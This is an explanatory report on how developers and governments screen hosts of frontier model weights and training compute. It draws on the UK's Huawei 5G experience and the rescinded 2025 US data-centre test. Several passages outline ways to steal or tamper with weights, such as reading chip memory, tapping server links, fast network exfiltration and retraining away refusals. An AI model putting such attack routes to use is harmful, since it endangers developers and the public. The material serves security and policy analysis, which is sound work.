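# Who may host frontier AI training compute and model weights: screening suppliers and controlling their access

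## What it means to host a frontier model, and who decides

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, develop them and run them in large data centres, which each draw tens to hundreds of megawatts of power, according to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026). The developer, the company that trains and owns the model, often owns neither the building nor the machines inside. A host is anyone whose premises, machines or staff hold a model or run its training, so one model can have several hosts at once. A developer that rents from a host is buying electricity and computing, but it is also placing the model, a very valuable file, in someone else's custody. This is why governments and developers screen hosts before accepting them.

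### What a host holds

The file contains the model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) described weights as massive matrices that are mostly stored in those centres, though researchers at some developers still kept copies on laptops. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without having paid for its training. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, puts that cost at hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering. Many of a model's safeguards are also in the weights, so a thief who can edit the file can train away the model's refusals. Thiergart worries as much about sabotage as about theft. Someone who quietly alters a model or its training data may degrade the model for a long time before the developer notices.

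Training takes place on a cluster of thousands of chips, connected so tightly that they work as one machine. The cluster periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, so that a crash loses hours of work rather than weeks. For inference, the later stage in which the finished model answers users, the developer copies the weights onto many machines, often in many places.

Training and inference expose different things to a host. A training host is close to the developer's code and data as well as its checkpoints, and Thiergart thinks algorithmic secrets are harder to guard than weights because a few lines of code may reveal them. Training is also hard to move. Cruzes rates its portability as low and that of inference as medium, though these are qualitative judgements. Inference is a risk because it involves many copies of the weights. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on reading weights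 out of chip memory, points out that finished checkpoints stay for long periods on chips owned by third parties.

Encryption protects weights on a disk or a cable, but they must be decrypted for use. To produce each word of an answer, a chip multiplies numbers that represent the text so far by the weights, layer after layer, and its circuits need the true values to do so. Existing methods of calculating on encrypted numbers are far too slow for a model of this size. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a specification for the most heavily protected sites, lists training, inference and fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose) among the operations that need direct access to weights. Confidential computing, hardware that keeps data encrypted outside a protected part of the chip, reduces the exposure but does not eliminate it. *AI Security Priorities* warns that even the most advanced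 deployments rest on dozens of components, and that an attacker who compromises any one of them can expose the weights.

A frontier model's weights are small enough to steal over a network. A hypothetical model with one trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, would take up two terabytes, which a connection of ten gigabits per second could transfer in about 27 minutes. This is only an illustration, since developers seldom publish the real counts, but it shows why the security of a host's outgoing network matters as well as its physical security.

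### The layers, and what each can do

Several companies usually stand between a developer and the chips that run its model. Their powers differ a good deal.

| Layer | What it controls | What it could do to a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | The chip's design, its built-in software and later updates | Observe, copy or alter through a hidden flaw or a malicious update; interrupt by withholding updates or spare parts |
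| Server maker | Circuit boards, and the small processor that lets staff restart or reprogram a server remotely | Interrupt or alter through that processor; let outsiders in by leaving it poorly protected |
| Building owner | Land, doors, and often power and cooling | Interrupt by cutting the power; let people in; copy only by getting someone to the machines |
| Data-centre operator | Floor staff, cabling, repairs | Interrupt; remove drives or attach devices in order to copy or alter; observe traffic; let technicians in |
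| Cloud operator | The software that divides machines among customers, and their accounts | Copy, observe or alter remotely, unless the hardware prevents it; suspend service; place other customers on the same machines |
| Developer | The model, its code, its keys and its own staff's access | All of these by right, as can a disloyal employee or an intruder using an employee's account |

Almost everyone in the table can interrupt a model. Even a landlord who cannot read the weights can stop a training run. Copying the weights requires more access, and *CloakLM* describes how an attacker might get it. A cloud operator typically gives the developer control of a virtual machine, a computer defined in software that runs inside a real one. Even if that virtual machine is wholly trustworthy, someone with access to the same hardware, or to a neighbouring virtual machine, can potentially read the weights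 from the chip's memory. An intruder with physical access to the server can fit a device to the link between the main processor and the AI chip and reconstruct the weights from the passing data, without touching the host's software. *CloakLM* lists these possible attacks to motivate a defence and does not indicate how often anyone has tried them.

People other than listed staff can also get physical access to the equipment. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations*, which predates the latest American rules, advises companies to consider who may have access during installation, repairs, site visits and government inspections.

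### The usual arrangements

A developer that owns its site does not need an outside landlord, operator or cloud company, but it still depends on the makers of chips and servers. Few developers can afford this. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have the money and credit to buy chips and build data centres, whereas younger companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have to rely on others, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource*. Owning a site also does not guarantee that it is secure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers.

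Most frontier developers without such means turn first to a large cloud company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its initial public offering, discloses commitments of at least $114.5 billion to Google through 2033, $110 billion to Amazon through 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) explains that Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. Large clouds have long experience isolating customers from one another, but they also have conflicts of interest. The prospectus describes the three as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", and Amazon holds an economic stake of roughly 9% in Anthropic.

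A neocloud is a newer company that mainly rents out AI chips. Some have hardly any record to examine. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* that Anthropic had signed a six-year, $10 billion agreement with Volta, a cloud company that had only just launched. Others have a complicated list of shareholders. Nscale, which has a campus in West Virginia and commitments from Anthropic of about $44.6 billion, recently raised money from the chip maker Nvidia and the Abu Dhabi Investment Council, according to Asianet Newsable's *This Nvidia-Backed Cloud Computing Firm Is Reportedly In Talks*. Neither investment shows that anyone else can direct Nscale, but a screener has to follow up investments like these.

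SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is one of Anthropic's largest hosts and fits neither description. It develops its own models and rents Nvidia chips to Anthropic under agreements worth up to $120.5 billion into 2029, according to the prospectus as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). A developer may therefore have to ask what a direct rival could learn from hosting its workloads, even if the rival's nationality and ownership raise no concerns.

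In a fourth arrangement, the developer puts its own machines in rented space. No cloud operator then administers the servers, but the landlord's staff still control physical access, power and sometimes repairs. Developers can take over parts of these lower layers without owning everything. For example, CNA's *Anthropic secures $3.4 billion generator deal for AI data centers, FT reports* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic bought commitments for 1.7 gigawatts of gas-fired generators in September 2026, though Reuters could not verify the report.

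Finally, a developer may work with a partner abroad that supplies the site and perhaps the chips. Any of the other arrangements can take this form, which gives a second state power over the site. Cruzes distinguishes legal sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to see what a system is doing and act on it. These partnerships can separate the two, since a contract can leave the developer as undisputed owner of the weights while the partner's staff run the building where they are stored.

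### Who decides

No single authority approves hosts. The state that controls the chips has the broadest authority, and at present that is chiefly the United States. Its export controls are run by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, requires an exporter to have a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre will supply significant computing power to certain foreign companies. The duties extend to whoever possesses the chips after export, including data-centre operators outside the United States, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

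Two terms determine which foreign companies count. Country Group D:5 is the American list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. For export purposes China includes Hong Kong, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), while the rule names Macau separately. The list's membership changes. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists 23 countries, Greenberg Traurig's later list adds Nicaragua, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, gives 22. A screener should therefore use the current regulation, not a saved copy.

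The ultimate parent is the company at the top of a chain of ownership. If a Singapore cloud company belongs to a Dutch holding company, which belongs to a group headquartered in Beijing, the Beijing group is the ultimate parent, and the American rule treats the Singapore company as if it were headquartered in Beijing too. According to Mondaq, BIS added this test to its chip rules in 2023 to stop companies in the listed countries from obtaining chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches.

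The state where the site is located also decides. It grants the permits and the power connection, its courts and police can enter the building, and it can demand information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported.

Investment reviewers examine who funds a host. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), for example, reviews foreign investments for national security risks. Greenberg Traurig notes that separate rules restrict American investment in AI and chip companies with close links to China. Public buyers have narrower power. A defence ministry can refuse to use a model on a host it distrusts, but its refusal does not bind private customers. If the ministry is important enough to the developer, though, its conditions may influence which host the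 developer chooses for all its customers.

The developer usually chooses the host and can ask for contract terms that no law requires, such as inspections, limits on who can enter the server room, and a right to end the contract. Its bargaining power is greatest before it signs, but even a customer this large has less of it when chips and electricity are scarce. Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, has called computing power "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress".

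### Trusting a host and trusting its customers

Discussions of data-centre security often treat two separate questions as one. The first is whether a host can be trusted with a model, since the host, or someone who gets in through it, could copy, alter or interrupt the developer's work. The second is whether the host's customers can be trusted with its chips, since a customer could rent computing power to build something the exporting state wants to prevent.

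The November 2026 rule is mostly about customers. Companies in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but in the middle of the decade they could apparently rent time on them in data centres elsewhere. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) links this gap to the rapid growth of chip imports into South-East Asia. BIS now expects exporters to find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them, though a host that passes every customer check can still be a poor place to keep a model. The rule also removed the American export control on model weights and a scheme for approving data centres in advance (Holland &amp; Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

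A well-guarded data centre in an allied country, with loyal staff and sound equipment, may be safe for an American developer's weights. But if it rents several thousand advanced chips to a company whose ultimate parent is in Shanghai, shipping chips to it would normally require a licence. Another site, whose only customer is the American developer, would pass a check on its customers, but the weights would be in danger if the guards admitted anyone in a contractor's jacket.

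The two questions overlap in places. A customer on neighbouring hardware may be able to attack the developer's virtual machine, so the developer also has reason to care who else rents from the host. Ownership matters to both questions, since a foreign parent might direct the host's staff or be the real customer for its chips. But the remedies differ. Checks on customers don't protect against a dishonest technician, and encryption that hides a model from its host may also make it harder for the host to see what a suspect customer is doing.

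### The order of the decision

It makes sense to start with the checks that can rule a host out and leave the expensive engineering for hosts that pass them. The legal check comes first, because there is little point in auditing a host that cannot obtain the chips. The second check is who owns the host, which the legal answer often depends on, and the third is which governments could compel the host to hand something over or shut something down. The remaining checks cover where the chips and other equipment come from and whether the site is secure against the attackers the developer expects. A host that passes still needs limits on what it can access, and someone has to keep checking that the facts behind the approval remain true.

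A developer has to negotiate its right to withdraw before it signs the contract. Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to computing power and chips through 2045 in agreements that it largely cannot back out of, according to The Indian Express. Under such an agreement, a developer that discovers in the third year that its supplier has a new foreign owner can leave without paying for the remaining years only if the contract already allows it.

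## How telecom suppliers were screened, and how models differ from network equipment

Several years before governments had to decide who may host AI models, they faced a similar decision about 5G mobile networks. When telephone companies began to install 5G, two of the main equipment suppliers were the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Governments had to decide whether companies that the Chinese state could influence should supply networks that hospitals, banks and emergency services depend on. They published much of what they decided and why, so 5G is the best-documented precedent for screening the hosts of AI models. The precedent is imperfect because a model is much easier to steal or move than a telephone network.

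### How Britain identified a high-risk vendor

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ that advises on computer security, uses the term high-risk vendor for a supplier that poses a greater risk to national security than others do. Under the criteria in its January 2020 advice (NCSC, 2020), it considers the scale of the vendor's presence in British and foreign networks, the quality and transparency of its engineering, its past behaviour, and whether it can keep supplying. It also considers the state where the vendor has its headquarters or main operations, including how much formal or informal influence that state has over the company, whether it could mount cyber attacks on British interests, and whether its security laws allow it to direct the company in ways that conflict with British law.

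The NCSC does not weight these criteria, set a pass mark or treat the list as exhaustive, so the result is a judgement. Huawei did badly on most of them. It had a large share of the British market, China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 could compel it to act against the UK, and the NCSC believed the Chinese state was already carrying out cyber attacks on British interests. Huawei's engineering was poor and its processes were opaque. American sanctions made its future supplies less reliable. The NCSC nevertheless told telephone companies not to assume that every high-risk vendor is Chinese.

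At first Britain restricted high-risk vendors without banning them. The NCSC advised operators to keep them out of security and monitoring systems and out of the core, the central computers that identify subscribers and direct traffic. A high-risk vendor could supply up to 35% of each type of equipment in the access network, the masts and cables that connect customers to the core. The cap balanced the risk of using high-risk vendors against the risk of a complete ban, which would have left operators dependent on fewer suppliers. No network could use equipment from more than one high-risk vendor, and none of that equipment could serve areas near certain sites important to national security.

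### What the evaluation centre could not assure

Britain also inspected Huawei's equipment through an unusual body, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in 2010. Huawei owned the centre and agreed its budget, but the staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers, and Ernst & Young audited their independence from Huawei's headquarters every year. An oversight board, chaired by the head of the NCSC with a Huawei executive as deputy, reported on the results.

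The centre's analysts studied Huawei's source code and tested its products alone and in the combinations that operators used. In 2019 they completed 42 evaluations of single products and four of larger deployments, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020). They found many basic flaws, including default passwords. They also found critical vulnerabilities in some broadband equipment, and Huawei introduced another major flaw when it fixed them. The NCSC then required Huawei to rewrite the code.

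The analysts also had to establish that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. They did this by checking whether the source code produced the same software Huawei had shipped, a test called binary equivalence. By the 2020 report, they had verified it for only eight product builds. Huawei also supplied different versions of the same product to different customers, so the analysts had to examine five versions of one 5G base station, the radio equipment at a mast, for just four operators.

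The board's confidence fell as the centre learned more. In the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), the board was satisfied that the centre's work had sufficiently mitigated the risks. In 2020 it could offer only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage them in the long term. A year later Huawei had repaired many individual faults, but the centre still found no overall improvement in quality, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). Repairs in the field were also slow. Many circuit boards ran an old operating system that was losing its maker's support, and Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced only 17% of them by the end of 2019 and another 35% during 2020.

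The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects, and it knew of no case of anyone exploiting them in Britain. The defects were dangerous because many attackers could have used them. After a decade of work by about forty vetted specialists, the government knew Huawei's faults in detail but had no proof of sabotage and could not rule it out in the future.

### The reversal of 2020

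The plan to let Huawei stay in 5G under a 35% cap lasted less than six months. In May 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's use of American technology to design and make chips. Huawei would have to change its products using tools the evaluation centre had never seen, so the NCSC concluded, without citing any discovery of spying, that it could no longer offer sufficient assurance about the new equipment. In July the government announced that operators would have to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and remove all of it by 2027. The minister responsible, Oliver Dowden, warned that this would delay Britain's 5G network by up to two years, according to ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn*.

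The ban became legally binding in October 2022, when ministers sent orders to 35 operators. The UK government's *Designated Vendor Direction* set deadlines of the end of 2023 for the core, the end of 2025 for the fast links within and between core networks, and the end of 2027 for everything else in 5G. It also made the 35% cap binding from 2023, as an interim limit in 5G and a continuing one in full-fibre broadband networks. Ministers had already relaxed two interim deadlines because a few operators might otherwise have suffered outages, according to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022). Comms Business' *BT misses deadline for Huawei removal* reports that BT, one of the largest operators, still missed its core deadline.

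Only the 2027 deadline remains, but outsiders can't easily tell how well operators have complied. Ofcom, the communications regulator, collects information about operators' progress and reports it to the minister, who decides whether they have complied. In *Freedom of Information request* (2026), Ofcom told a member of the public that it held no list of breaches by the four largest operators.

### The European toolbox and the American list

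The European Union agreed on common criteria but left the decisions to its member states. Its 5G toolbox of January 2020 recommends that they assess each supplier's risk profile, restrict high-risk suppliers, and exclude them from the most sensitive parts of the network where necessary. The non-technical criteria come from a joint risk assessment the member states published three months earlier. They cover the supplier's links to a government outside the EU, that country's laws (especially if it lacks democratic checks), the supplier's ownership, and the country's ability to apply pressure, including through the place of manufacture.

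These criteria are close to the British ones, but the toolbox is not binding and states applied it very unevenly. In June 2023 the European Commission reported that 24 member states had adopted or were preparing laws allowing them to restrict suppliers, but only ten had imposed restrictions. Germany eventually negotiated contracts requiring its three main mobile operators to remove critical Huawei and ZTE components from their 5G cores by the end of 2026, with a second stage running to 2029, according to heise online's *5G Security Network*. The consultancy Strand Consult estimates that 95% of core networks in the EU no longer contain high-risk suppliers' equipment, and that Germany, Italy and Spain account for more than 55% of the remaining replacement problem, according to Telepolis' *Miliardy na wymianę chińskiego sprzętu. Operatorzy i analitycy spierają się o koszty*.

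The Commission now wants to make removal compulsory. A revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act, which EU legislators were still considering in July 2026, would give operators three years to remove high-risk suppliers' equipment. Germany and Spain opposed the plan in May, according to Mediasat's *Відмова від Huawei обійдеться операторам ЄС утричі дорожче, ніж рахував Брюссель* (2026). The Commission expects operators to spend about €10–13 billion, whereas GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile industry's association, puts the cost at €30–40 billion in a study that seven groups of operators commissioned. The estimates differ partly because the Commission counted only mobile networks, but GSMA Intelligence's figure for mobile networks alone is still higher, at €16–22 billion. Critics object that the industry's figure includes equipment that operators would have replaced anyway.

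In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) publishes a Covered List of communications equipment and services that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. It does so under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, which became law in 2020, and adds only products that Congress or national security agencies have identified as posing that risk. The first list, published in March 2021, included equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese manufacturers. Operators cannot spend certain federal subsidies on listed equipment, and in November 2022 the FCC stopped authorising new listed equipment for sale. The list is still in force and now extends beyond telecom suppliers to foreign-made drones, which the FCC added in December 2025.

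Replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment cost far more than Congress first provided. Congress set aside $1.9 billion to reimburse smaller operators that removed it, but the FCC calculated in 2022 that eligible costs came to about $4.98 billion. Congress did not cover the difference until December 2024, when it allowed the FCC to borrow another $3.08 billion. Until then, many small operators had to remove the equipment with less than half the money they needed.

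### How a model differs from a network

Removing a hostile supplier's equipment from a network ends most of the supplier's access, although it does not recover anything the supplier has already intercepted. Removing a model from a hostile host may achieve much less, because the host could have copied the weights in under an hour, and the copy would still work anywhere the host took it. The copy would lose value only as newer models surpassed it.

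Britain's 35% cap is a poor guide for hosts. In a telephone network, a cap limits how many customers lose service if one supplier fails or turns hostile. But a host with a complete copy of the weights has the whole model, whether it supplies 35% of the developer's computing or 3%. A cap would still help with interruption, since a developer that spreads its work over several hosts can survive the loss of one. However, it would also mean more copies of the weights in more places.

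Equipment makers and hosts also have different kinds of access. A company that makes routers, the machines that direct traffic through a network, reaches its customers' networks through the software it ships, later updates and visits by its engineers. The British direction therefore requires operators to have Huawei's updates evaluated before installing them, except in emergencies, and to supervise Huawei's engineers. A host has the machines holding the weights in its building or under its staff's control, so it can reach a model without an update.

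The closest telecom equivalent to hosting is a managed service, in which the supplier's staff run network equipment for a telecom operator. Britain was stricter about these services than about equipment. The direction banned Huawei's managed services as soon as it took effect, except for specialist maintenance that only Huawei could provide, but gave operators five more years to remove the last of its 5G equipment.

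Encryption gives a developer less protection than it gives a telephone user. The NCSC accepted that government communications could cross public networks containing a high-risk vendor's equipment, because departments secure those communications themselves rather than relying on the network. A developer can encrypt model weights while they are being sent or stored, but encryption cannot fully protect them while the model runs.

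National borders also matter less for computing than for telecoms. Britain could address its orders to 35 operators because they ran networks on British territory, which callers there had to use. A British developer, however, can easily rent chips in Malaysia. If Britain excluded a host from its territory, British developers could still place models with that host abroad unless the government also regulated the developers. A state that controls the supply of chips can reach foreign hosts directly, which is one reason American export law matters so much here.

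Developers can change hosts faster than telephone companies can replace network equipment. Britain allowed more than seven years for the removal of Huawei's 5G equipment, since engineers had to visit and rebuild sites across the country. A developer can send its weights to a new host the same day, although it still needs enough free chips there, and a training run is harder to move than a finished model. But the old host may say that it has deleted every copy without being able to prove it.

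A model's sensitivity also changes faster than a network's. The evaluation centre aimed to examine every relevant Huawei product at least once every two years. In that time a developer may replace its leading model several times, and a newer model may help with cyber attacks or weapons in ways its predecessor could not. An approval based on last year's model may therefore be too lenient for this year's. A model can also become less sensitive, because once its developer publishes the weights, a host no longer needs to keep them secret.

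The telecom rules separated the core of a network from its less sensitive edges. A model has no comparable edge, because a host that serves it to users normally needs all of its weights. It makes more sense to set access by model, so that a less secure host can run an older or less capable model but not the newest one.

### Which criteria carry over

Most of the NCSC's criteria are still useful for hosts, though some need adjusting.

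| Criterion for telecom vendors | Use for a model's host |
|---|---|
| Influence of the home state | Carries over with more force, because the host's staff may be able to reach the weights directly |
| Laws that let the state direct the company | Carries over, but a screener must also consider the state where the site is located and any state with power over key staff |
| The home state's ability to mount cyber attacks | Carries over in part: a capable state can attack hosts of any nationality, so every host needs protection against it |
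| Quality and transparency of engineering | Carries over, and extends to guards, repairs and outgoing connections as well as software |
| Past behaviour | Carries over where a record exists; some neoclouds have almost none |
| Continuity of supply | Carries over for interruption, but shows little about the risk of theft |
| Share of the national market | Matters for dependence but not for theft, since one copy is enough |

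State influence, legal compulsion and engineering quality therefore remain central. The main new question is which model the host will hold, which telecom screeners did not need to ask in this form.

### Whether to treat hosts like telecom vendors

The best argument for doing so is that inspection cannot remove the risk of compulsion. The British direction states that China can require Huawei's employees to act without the company's knowledge. If the same is true of a host's employees, honest managers are no protection, and a clean audit today cannot rule out a technician acting under orders next year. Even with Huawei's source code, government backing and years to work, British analysts could provide only limited assurance. A data centre is unlikely to be easier to assess, because it changes with every repair and new member of staff.

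Banning a supplier late is also expensive. By July 2019 Huawei had an estimated 44% of Britain's full-fibre broadband network and 35% of its mobile access network, so operators had a lot of equipment to replace when the government changed its mind. AI developers are becoming similarly dependent on their hosts through long contracts such as Anthropic's, so a late ban on a main host would be very costly.

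The best argument against copying the telecom approach is that it focuses on a supplier's nationality, when a thief may exploit ordinary carelessness. The flaws in Huawei's products were mostly failures of basic engineering, which a host from a friendly country can have too. Such a host would pass the tests of state influence and legal compulsion, but a foreign intelligence service could still break in and take the weights.

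Exclusion also increases dependence on the suppliers that remain. A review published by the UK government raises particular concern about the prominent role of one company, Ericsson, in Britain's mobile core. GSMA Intelligence predicts that excluding Chinese suppliers would raise the price of mobile network equipment in the EU by 24%, though its sponsors have an interest in a high estimate. A developer with fewer hosts to choose from would have less power to demand good security from any of them. Governments have not published evidence that the telecom bans prevented particular attacks, so it is hard to say how much the bans improved security.

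These objections show that excluding suppliers is not enough, but they do not refute the argument about compulsion. A developer can require a careless host to improve its security, but neither the developer nor the host can change what a foreign state may order the host to do. For the most capable unpublished models, a hostile state's power to compel the host is a good reason to refuse it, even if its engineering is excellent. For less sensitive models the same risk may be tolerable. In either case the developer has to decide before the weights arrive, because if it changes its mind later, the weights may already have been copied. Britain, by contrast, could reverse its decision on Huawei and spend seven years removing the equipment.

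## The 2025 United States test for data centres, written and never enforced

In January 2025 the United States wrote a test for data centres that took account of which AI model they would hold. Its 19 conditions covered investors, equipment, guards, staff and the storage of weights in far more detail than the telecom criteria. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the test, and rescinded it on 19 November 2026. The test is still the most detailed American attempt to set out what a host of frontier models should have to prove.

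The conditions are in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, an appendix to the export regulations. They were part of BIS's larger *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required a licence to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced unpublished models, to any country, with exceptions for recipients that BIS considered low-risk.

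The exceptions depended on which of three groups a country belonged to. The D:5 countries and Macau stayed under their existing strict controls. The favoured group was the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies based and operating in these countries could generally have bought advanced chips without a licence. All other countries, including Poland and India, were in a middle group. Lawyers called the favoured and middle groups Tier 1 and Tier 2, as in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

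For each country in the middle group, BIS would normally have approved licences up to a total of 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027 and refused any beyond that total. TPP, or total processing performance, is the export-control measure of a chip's computing power, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations it performs each second by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. Each country's limit was therefore about 50,000 H100s, which is small for a country that wants to host frontier AI.

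### Universal and national validated end users

A host could avoid the national limit by becoming a validated end user (VEU), a recipient that BIS approves in advance so that suppliers don't need a licence for each shipment. BIS opened this status to data centres in October 2024, and the 2025 rule divided it into two types.

Universal status was for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the favoured group. One approval would have let such a company build data centres anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries, provided it gave BIS 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new site. BIS said it would decide complete applications within 30 days "as appropriate", and it could not add conditions beyond those in Supplement No. 10. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies, contains the application rules.

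National status was mainly for companies from the middle group. It covered one country at a time, and BIS could add conditions based on the risks there. Each company had a separate limit in each country. The limit was set to rise from 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 to 5,064 million TPP (about 320,000 H100s) in 2027. BIS chose these figures to keep the clusters about 12 months, or one generation, behind the size it expected the most advanced models to need. Applicants had to list their current and potential customers and explain how they would verify that their chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

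The rule was inconsistent about what the applicant's government had to do. Supplement No. 10 required an arrangement between that government and the United States for national status, but the application rules provided only that the United States might seek assurances. BIS could revoke the company's status if either government ended an arrangement.

The owner of the chips was supposed to apply, regardless of who owned the building. If another company operated the chips, it needed its own approval, and BIS could demand written assurances from others involved in the site, such as the landlord or the firm supplying the guards. A developer with several layers of hosts could not rely on just one host's good record.

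### Military ties, investors and equipment

Supplement No. 10 began by requiring a host to have either a record of secure operation, compliance with American export law and respect for human rights, or a credible plan to achieve all three. A new company, such as a recently founded neocloud, could therefore have qualified without a record.

The host also had to have no ties to the foreign military and military-intelligence bodies defined in the export regulations. This condition covered its parent companies, its subsidiaries and their staff in their professional roles. Ties included research agreements and joint activities, so a company with no Chinese shareholders could still have failed because a subsidiary had a joint research project with a Chinese military institute.

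The third condition covered money and equipment. A host had to report any shares that a company based in Macau or a D:5 country held in it, any debt it owed to such a company, and any joint venture with one. The same applied to anyone on either of two American blacklists, the Commerce Department's Entity List and the Treasury's list of sanctioned parties. Wherever it was based, the host also had to follow the American restrictions on investment in Chinese technology as if it were an American company.

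The test exempted investments below 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower, but only if the host's shares traded mainly on an exchange in a favoured country. Using the lower figure made the exemption very narrow. In a host worth $50 billion, 1% would be $500 million, so the limit was $1 million. The 1% figure would have applied only to companies worth less than $100 million, which could hardly afford a frontier data centre. A Chinese fund with $2 million of shares in the $50 billion host would own 0.004% of it, and the host would still have had to report the holding. Investors acting together counted as one, as did bodies controlled by the same government, so two Chinese state funds with $600,000 each would also have crossed the limit. Compliance might have been difficult, because a listed company often cannot see who is behind small holdings in brokers' accounts.

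Reporting an investment did not disqualify the host, but a later condition required the host and its parents to be free of foreign ownership, control or influence connected with Macau or a D:5 country. BIS would have judged this partly by the rules for American contractors that handle classified information. It would also have considered the host's finances, its managers' connections, its record on technology transfers and any other way a foreign interest could influence its operations. Like the British telecom criteria, the test set no threshold for passing. Influence by a state outside D:5 did not count under this condition, even if that state could direct the host completely.

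The equipment rules were stricter. A host had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or advanced networking equipment from companies based in Macau or the D:5 countries, or on anything on the FCC's Covered List. The American telecom exclusions would therefore have applied inside foreign data centres too.

### The geographic caps

A host also needed permission to transfer chips to companies from Macau or a D:5 country. A universal VEU had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries, and had to keep most of its computing power in the favoured group of countries.

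The caps applied to the total TPP of the advanced chips that a company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. The company could have placed up to 25% of that total outside the favoured countries, with no more than 7% in any one country outside them. An American company would also have had to keep at least half of the total in the United States.

| Location | Japanese company with 1,000,000 chips | American company with 1,000,000 chips |
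|---|---|---|
| United States | No minimum | At least 500,000 |
| Favoured countries, including the United States | At least 750,000 | At least 750,000 |
| Middle-group countries, in total | At most 250,000 | At most 250,000 |
| Any one middle-group country | At most 70,000 | At most 70,000 |
| Macau and D:5 countries | None | None |

Under the two limits, a company needed sites in at least four middle-group countries to use its full allowance of 250,000 chips, because three countries at 70,000 each would hold only 210,000. To put 140,000 chips in a single middle-group country, a company would have had to own two million in total. The caps therefore favoured the largest cloud companies, which had enough chips at home to be allowed large sites abroad. A smaller company with 100,000 chips could have put only 7,000 of them in India, for example, however secure its Indian data centre was.

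### Where a controlled model could be trained and stored

The strictest limits applied to models that BIS classified as ECCN 4E091, one of the numbers it uses for controlled goods and technology. These were models with unpublished weights whose training, including fine-tuning, had used at least 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) operations. A cluster of 30,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would take a little over three months to reach that total.

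BIS used the amount of computation as a proxy for a model's abilities because developers set it before training begins and because, for a given design, more computation usually produces a better model. It acknowledged that better measures might appear. It also noted that developers' secret improvements in algorithms could produce a more capable model with the same amount of computation, which weakens the proxy.

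Published models were exempt. So were closed models less capable than the best published one, since an adversary would have no reason to steal a model worse than one it could download. As published models improved, older closed models would have become exempt.

BIS also claimed authority over controlled models that foreign developers trained on chips subject to American export rules. A French developer that trained such a model on Nvidia chips in France would have needed American permission, through a licence or an exception, to send its weights to India.

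A VEU could not carry out any part of a controlled model's training outside the favoured countries without permission, so splitting a training run between countries did not avoid the restriction. It also could not rent out chips for such training to a company from outside the group. Fine-tuning was allowed if it used no more than 25% of the original training operations. For a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations, the limit was 10²⁶.

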